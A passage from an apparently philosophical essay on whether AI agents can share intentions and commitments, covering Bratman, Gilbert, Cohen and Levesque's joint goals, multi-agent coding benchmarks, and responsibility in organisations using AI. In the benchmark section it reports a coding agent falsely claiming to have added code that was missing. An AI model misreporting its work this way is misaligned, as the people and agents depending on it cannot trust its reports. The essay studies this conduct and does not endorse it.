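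*Acting with AI* (2026), which is about who should pay when an AI agent causes harm, calls work like Tessa's a "functional illusion" of shared activity in Bratman's sense. It gives three reasons: current AI systems don't form we-intentions, have no normative commitments and can't take part in genuine common knowledge. For these claims it cites a work from 2004, long before today's language models. The first two reasons also don't count against shared activity in Bratman's sense, since he asks only for ordinary intentions about what "we" will do and leaves obligations out of his conditions. For common knowledge, he requires only that each party could find out the facts from the evidence. Tessa can read the agent's plan, and the agent can read her messages, but she can't easily find out whether the plan in the file guides the agent. So the paper's practical worry is a good one, even though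 its argument is weak. Tessa may believe she has a partner with a plan, when the agent's behaviour only happens to fit hers until something goes wrong.

Searle's theory describes that possibility well. To share an intention, each partner would need a we-intention. Searle argued in his Chinese room thought experiment that running a program is never enough for understanding, so he would deny that the agent has one. But Tessa could still have one, just as the man pushing the stalled car has one although the stranger beside him is only stretching. Ludwig's principle that mental states must be connected with consciousness would also rule out a we-intention in the agent, unless the agent is conscious.

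Some philosophers look for something between using a tool and having a partner. Strasser (2024) observes that philosophers' conditions for joint action are too demanding for children and nonhuman animals as well as for artificial systems, and proposes a category of "quasi-social" joint action between participants with unequal abilities. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that people coupled with language models can produce "midtended" agency, which is closer to intentional agency than earlier tools made possible. These proposals suit Tessa's case, since the agent clearly contributes more to their work than a hammer does to a carpenter's. But she can't tell from either proposal whether the agent will keep working towards Friday's deadline when she isn't looking, which is what Bratman's conditions are about.

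### Could the agent owe Tessa anything?

On Gilbert's theory, the agent's "Sure" must express a real readiness to be jointly committed. Being manufactured doesn't rule this out, since the creatures that the Gilbert firm sells to Dee can make joint commitments. But Gilbert stipulates this, so the story doesn't show whether an existing AI system can. She thinks people can have the concept of joint commitment without being able to put it into words. Tessa's agent, by contrast, may lack the concept even though it can explain fluently why Harry shouldn't go to the cinema without telling Gina. Its explanation is weaker evidence that it grasps the concept than the same explanation from a child would be, because the model's training text contained many such explanations.

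Carassa, Colombetti and Morganti (2008), in *The Role of Joint Commitment in Intersubjectivity*, interpret Gilbert as holding that certain mental representations are necessary and sufficient for people to be jointly committed. If so, the agent doesn't need feelings or a body, but it must be ready to be jointly committed with Tessa and know that she is ready too. Carassa and colleagues also think that joint commitments primarily serve to give people a sound basis for predicting what others will do. A long record of doing what it said it would do would therefore be a good reason to treat the agent as committed. It wouldn't be conclusive, since a train timetable also helps people make predictions without being party to a commitment.

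If Tessa and the agent are jointly committed, each has the standing to make demands of the other. Suppose that on Thursday she finds a ready-made booking system and closes the agent's window for good. Hardly anyone would say that she needed its agreement. Gilbert can explain this by a special understanding that a person may stop working with an AI agent at any time, like the understanding among the people playing around with a football. This leaves the agent with little to demand. While the work continues, it might object if Tessa deleted its pages without warning, and it could certainly produce the words of a rebuke. But on Gilbert's account, those words would have authority only if she and the agent had made a joint commitment together, so the agent's complaints can't show that it is a party to one.

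Gilbert's theory more easily allows for obligations to an AI agent than moral explanations do. She doesn't base directed obligations on anyone's interests, so it wouldn't matter if the agent had none. On Alonso's view, a person has to protect her partner from loss, and it is unclear what an AI agent could lose. Scanlon's Principle F requires a partner who wants to be assured.

In practice, an agent's obligations to the people it works with matter more than their obligations to it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) concerns who has standing over the commitments agents make in group chats. Suppose an agent tells Tessa and two colleagues that it will have the pages ready by noon. Can Tessa alone release it? As with Queenie and her companions, Gilbert's answer depends on whether the agent made one commitment with all three or a separate promise to each. *Empty Commitments* (2026) is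 about promises that agents cannot keep. For instance, an agent might say it will check the website on Saturday when nothing will start it up that day.

Whether people *feel* bound to an AI partner is a separate question, and an easier one to test. Researchers could retell Gomez-Lavin and Rachar's stories with an AI agent as one of the partners, and ask whether the person has to give notice before leaving. In three studies with 628 participants, Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* examined how people assign blame when a person and a machine independently contribute to the same harm. But people can blame a machine without being its partner, as a pedestrian might blame a driverless car. People would give better evidence of felt commitment if they turned down a more attractive task, or apologised before they stopped, because they were working with the machine. Even this would not show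 whether the machine was committed to them.

### Joint goals and the duty to inform

The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque asked what agents of any kind, including robots, need to work as a team. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque 1991) contrasts ordinary traffic, in which drivers coordinate without teamwork, with a convoy. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes 1990) had already used the convoy to define a joint goal.

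In their example, driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Suppose each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. Nothing in these intentions stops A from speeding away if he realises that he doesn't know where B lives, or B from pulling over to enjoy the scenery if he recognises a street. Even if neither makes such a discovery, the convoy can fall apart when B pulls over because of car trouble, since A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B can foresee this, so he may be afraid to stop.

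Levesque and colleagues first define a *persistent goal* for a single agent. The agent believes that the goal has not yet been achieved, wants it to be achieved, and continues to want this until it believes that the goal has been achieved, that it is impossible, or that the reason for having it no longer holds. Replacing "believes" with "they mutually believe" is not enough to extend this definition to two agents. (Mutual belief is close to common knowledge, except that it can be false.) Suppose A alone discovers that the goal is impossible. A rational agent must then drop it, so the two no longer both have it. But the extended definition required them to keep the goal until they *mutually* believed it was impossible, so by that definition they never had a joint goal.

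The solution is to require less of each agent. A has a *weak goal*, relative to B, if one of these is true:

- A does not believe that the goal has been achieved, and wants it to be;
- A believes that it has been achieved, and wants this to become mutual belief;
- A believes that it is impossible, and wants this to become mutual belief.

Two agents *x* and *y* then have a *joint persistent goal* *p*, for a reason *q*, if

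> MB(not *p*) and MG(*p*) and UNTIL [MB(*p*) or MB(never *p*) or MB(not *q*)], WMG(*p*)

MB means that *x* and *y* mutually believe something, MG(*p*) that they mutually believe both want *p*, and WMG(*p*) that they mutually believe each has *p* as a weak goal. In words, they know that they haven't yet achieved the goal and that both want to. Until they mutually believe that the matter is closed, each can count on the other either to be working towards the goal or to be trying to tell them why they aren't.

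In the convoy, B must therefore signal when he knows his way, and until he signals, A will assume that he is still following. Levesque and colleagues prove that each agent in a joint persistent goal also has the goal individually. So if Ned privately decides that the top of the hill is out of reach, he and Olive no longer have a joint persistent goal, but he now has the goal of letting her know. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare course note, the 1991 paper keeps this idea and mainly adds an analysis of sequential actions.

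The duty to inform looks weaker than Gilbert's concurrence criterion, because B need not ask A for anything. The two theories hardly differ when the goal is impossible, since Gilbert too thinks that people who cannot go on usually don't need permission to stop. They differ when B could continue but would rather not. What B must do then depends on the reason *q*, which a designer can choose. Suppose *q* is that both drivers still want the convoy. In the version in the computer scientist Peter Stone's lecture slides, an agent who believes that the goal has become irrelevant must make this known to the team. B then has to tell A but doesn't need A's permission, which is roughly what most participants thought about the walkers on Fifth Avenue. If *q* is instead that the drivers have not agreed to stop, only an agreement can end the commitment for that reason, much as Gilbert requires.

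However, these rules do not create obligations. Levesque and colleagues hold that joint intentions ultimately reduce to the participants' mental states, so what they call "joint commitment" is a singularist notion. Their definition also covers how the agents will behave in the future. If B comes to know his way and goes home without trying to tell A, it follows that they never had a joint persistent goal, so nobody can break a commitment of this kind. On Gilbert's theory, Harry was committed to the library trip even if he went to the cinema, so Gina can complain. But because joint persistent goals do not create obligations, artificial agents can have them more easily than joint commitments in Gilbert's sense. The agents need beliefs and goals about each other, but don't have to understand what it is to owe someone an action.

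### What teams of language models do

Engineers later used this theory to build software in which team members send messages to establish mutual belief when they take up or drop a joint goal. Teams of language models mostly lack such a structure. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) criticizes current work on AI agents for concentrating on single agents and neglecting the roles, norms and verified communication that earlier researchers studied.

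*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well pairs of coding agents work together. In each of 652 tasks, two agents had to add different features to the same program. They worked on separate copies, could message each other at any time, and passed only if the merged program met both features' requirements. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that did both jobs. Messages helped the agents avoid conflicting edits but did not make them significantly more successful.

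Khatua and colleagues reviewed 50 failed attempts by hand and attributed 32 per cent of them to broken commitments. In one, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines of the program and later reported that it had done so, but the merged program did not contain the check. The duty to inform requires an agent to tell its partner when the work is finished, but this report was false, and the partner, working on a separate copy, couldn't verify it. In another failed attempt, one agent asked which approach the other preferred and received no answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) quotes an exchange in which one agent warned its partner that adding a certain section would cause a conflict. The partner replied that it would add the complete section, and then added it.

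Probably few of these pairs had a joint goal. Each agent could see only its own feature, and its goal was to get that feature into the merged program. To have a joint persistent goal, both agents would have to want the whole program to work and to keep each other informed until it did. Some pairs may have adopted such a goal through their messages. In successful attempts, the agents sometimes divided the work and each explicitly confirmed the division, much as Harry confirmed the library trip by saying "Sure".

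In a rerun that CooperBench (2026) published in May, apparently with the newer model GPT-5.5, two agents did better when they were organised as a team. Two agents that shared their work but had no further structure passed 51 per cent of tasks, while one agent working alone passed 56 per cent. A team with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared scratchpad passed 61 per cent. In smaller tests, the full team passed 31 of 50 tasks, but only 20 of 48 without the task list and 15 of 46 without the scratchpad. Removing the team's protocol, under which the lead spent time reminding the other agent to mark items as done, did not lower the pass rate, which was then 62 per cent on the full set.

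One possible reason, based on Levesque and colleagues' theory, is that agents need messages about the state of their goal only if they can't both already see it, and the lead could see the other agent's finished work. However, the lead also had to combine the two pieces of work into one program, a job assigned to nobody in the unstructured pairs. Much of the improvement may have come from that rather than from a joint goal.

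Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers programmers a similar arrangement. According to its documentation, which still called the feature experimental in April 2026, one agent leads, assigns tasks and combines the results, while the others work independently and can message one another. Osmani, in *Claude Code Swarms*, describes a shared task list that tracks which tasks depend on others. These tools give agents good ways to find out that a task is finished. They don't guarantee that an agent that privately finds a task impossible will try to make sure the others know, because that depends on how the model behaves. They also have nothing like Gilbert's requirement of consent. The lead is in charge because of how the software set up the team, whereas Tom could choose a place for himself and Jane only because they had agreed that he would.

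### Organisations that include AI systems

Even if Tessa and her agent did share an intention, that alone would not make them a group agent. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point about workers on strike, who may share intentions and act jointly, though the agents are still the individual workers. List thinks an organisation is an agent in its own right if it has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on both. None of these conditions depends on what the agent is made of, so an AI system can meet them too. List suggests that group agents are a special case of AI, in which the "hardware" is social rather than electronic. Kendy Hess took up a similar comparison in a lecture subtitled "Organizational Structure as AI Technology", listed in the programme of the Oxford Institute for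 Ethics in AI's 2025 conference, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*.

List thinks that companies and states really are agents, because social scientists cannot explain what they do without ascribing goals and beliefs to them. Moen's doubts about such ascriptions apply here too. But List thinks that people's ability to interpret something as an agent is only evidence that it is one. A thermostat-like program would not be an agent just because people found it convenient to say it "wants" warmth. It would also need to have the relevant states.

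If List is right, an organisation doesn't stop being an agent when AI systems fill some of its positions. Suppose an AI system replaces traveller B and casts the same votes about the train. The majorities and the group's decision stay the same. But this does not make the AI system a party to a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. If the humans set up the voting procedure and the system only supplies answers, only the humans are jointly committed to following the procedure.

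*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) defends a stronger claim, that people and AI systems can together form a collective agent if their goals align, their abilities complement each other, and their interaction is stable. The paper contrasts this with the theories of Bratman and Gilbert, which it takes to require shared consciousness, though neither does. The three conditions are also rather easy to meet. A driver and a reliable navigation device have complementary abilities, interact stably, and in a sense share the goal of reaching the same destination, but they do not seem to form a collective agent.

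The paper answers this kind of objection by distinguishing contributions that partly constitute the group's thinking from those that merely help it. List's account gives one way to make the distinction precise. A lender might use AI systems both to correct the spelling in its letters and to decide who gets a loan. When the loan system approves an application, the lender has approved it under its own procedure. The loan system therefore partly constitutes how the lender decides, but the spelling checker does not.

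### Who answers for what the organisation does?

An organisation can have goals without being answerable for pursuing them. List compares such an organisation to non-human animals, which act on their goals but can't be responsible for what they do. He argues that an agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can judge its options as right or wrong and respond to that judgement, has access to the information it needs, and has control over what it does.

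List wants to be able to hold organisations and AI systems responsible because otherwise nobody may be fully responsible for serious harm. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy from top to bottom, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks treating the company itself as responsible could have filled this gap in responsibility. He expects similar gaps when AI systems act autonomously, even if everyone who designed and approved them was careful. He therefore proposes that regulators allow such systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible, or if particular people or companies take on full liability for them.

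*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects to both options. It may be a long time before anyone can build an AI system capable of moral judgement, and waiting for one could deprive patients of medical systems that make fewer mistakes than doctors. Making someone else strictly liable places the burden on people who, by List's own description, aren't fully responsible. The reply also argues that the analogy with companies is incomplete. A company consists of its members, some of whom have accepted responsibility for it, but nobody stands in that relation to an AI system. List himself acknowledges part of this difference when he notes that a group's attitudes depend on those of its members, while designers only influence what an AI system comes to do. The reply suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate victims without blaming anyone.

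That is a good answer to someone who mainly wants victims to be paid, but not to someone who thinks the ferry company did something wrong and should have to admit it. The reply's point about membership is also less of a problem for an organisation that uses AI than for an AI system on its own, since the organisation still has human members. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further, arguing that responsibility gaps around AI reduce either to the familiar problem of dividing responsibility among many people or to the responsibility of collective agents.

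Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, asks when a group with both human and AI members is culpable. A company made up of people can grasp moral matters because its members can. Storrs-Fox thinks current AI systems probably cannot, so a mixed group must rely on its human members for moral understanding. He argues that a group is culpable for an action only if it could bring that understanding to bear on the action. This requires people to play an appropriate part in bringing the action about, not merely to belong to the organisation. He leaves open what that part is.

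Suppose a lender's AI systems handle every application from start to finish, while its human staff maintain the building and pay the bills. The systems begin to reject everyone from a poor district. On Storrs-Fox's view, the lender may not be culpable for these rejections. Storrs-Fox also holds that the human employees need not be a group agent by themselves, any more than a company's left-handed employees are, so they may not be culpable as a group either.

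This seems to give organisations an incentive to remove people from decisions they would rather not answer for. The best reply is that the directors took part in an earlier action, the decision to let the systems work unsupervised, and the lender can be culpable for that. List's account supports this reply, because the roles it treats as carrying responsibility include authorising and designing a system as well as operating it. The reply is weaker if the directors took every reasonable precaution, which is when List expects a gap in responsibility.

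Storrs-Fox's condition would also serve no purpose if AI systems came to understand moral matters themselves. Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) that even a robot with every capacity moral agency requires would not be responsible, because its history would deprive it of the necessary autonomy. If they are right, the creatures in Gilbert's story, whose owner chooses their commitments, might not be morally responsible for carrying them out. They could still owe it to one another to do their parts, since Gilbert holds that these obligations are not moral and that people can have them even under coercion. So an AI system could in principle be open to a partner's rebuke even if it could not be morally blamed.

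At present, people usually keep some of the roles that Storrs-Fox cares about. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes teams in which people and AI agents agree on who does what. Agents plan, write and review code on their own schedules, while people set the goals and review what the agents produce. A reviewer who reads and understands a change, and could reject it, plausibly gives the team the capacity that Storrs-Fox requires. A reviewer with the same formal role who approves hundreds of changes a day without reading them does not.

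None of this depends on whether the organisation or its AI systems are conscious. As with companies, List thinks consciousness matters to whether an AI system could have a stronger moral status of its own, a possibility he called very hypothetical in 2021. If one of the lender's AI systems were conscious, the resulting moral claims would belong to that system, not the lender, just as an employee's claims belong to the employee.
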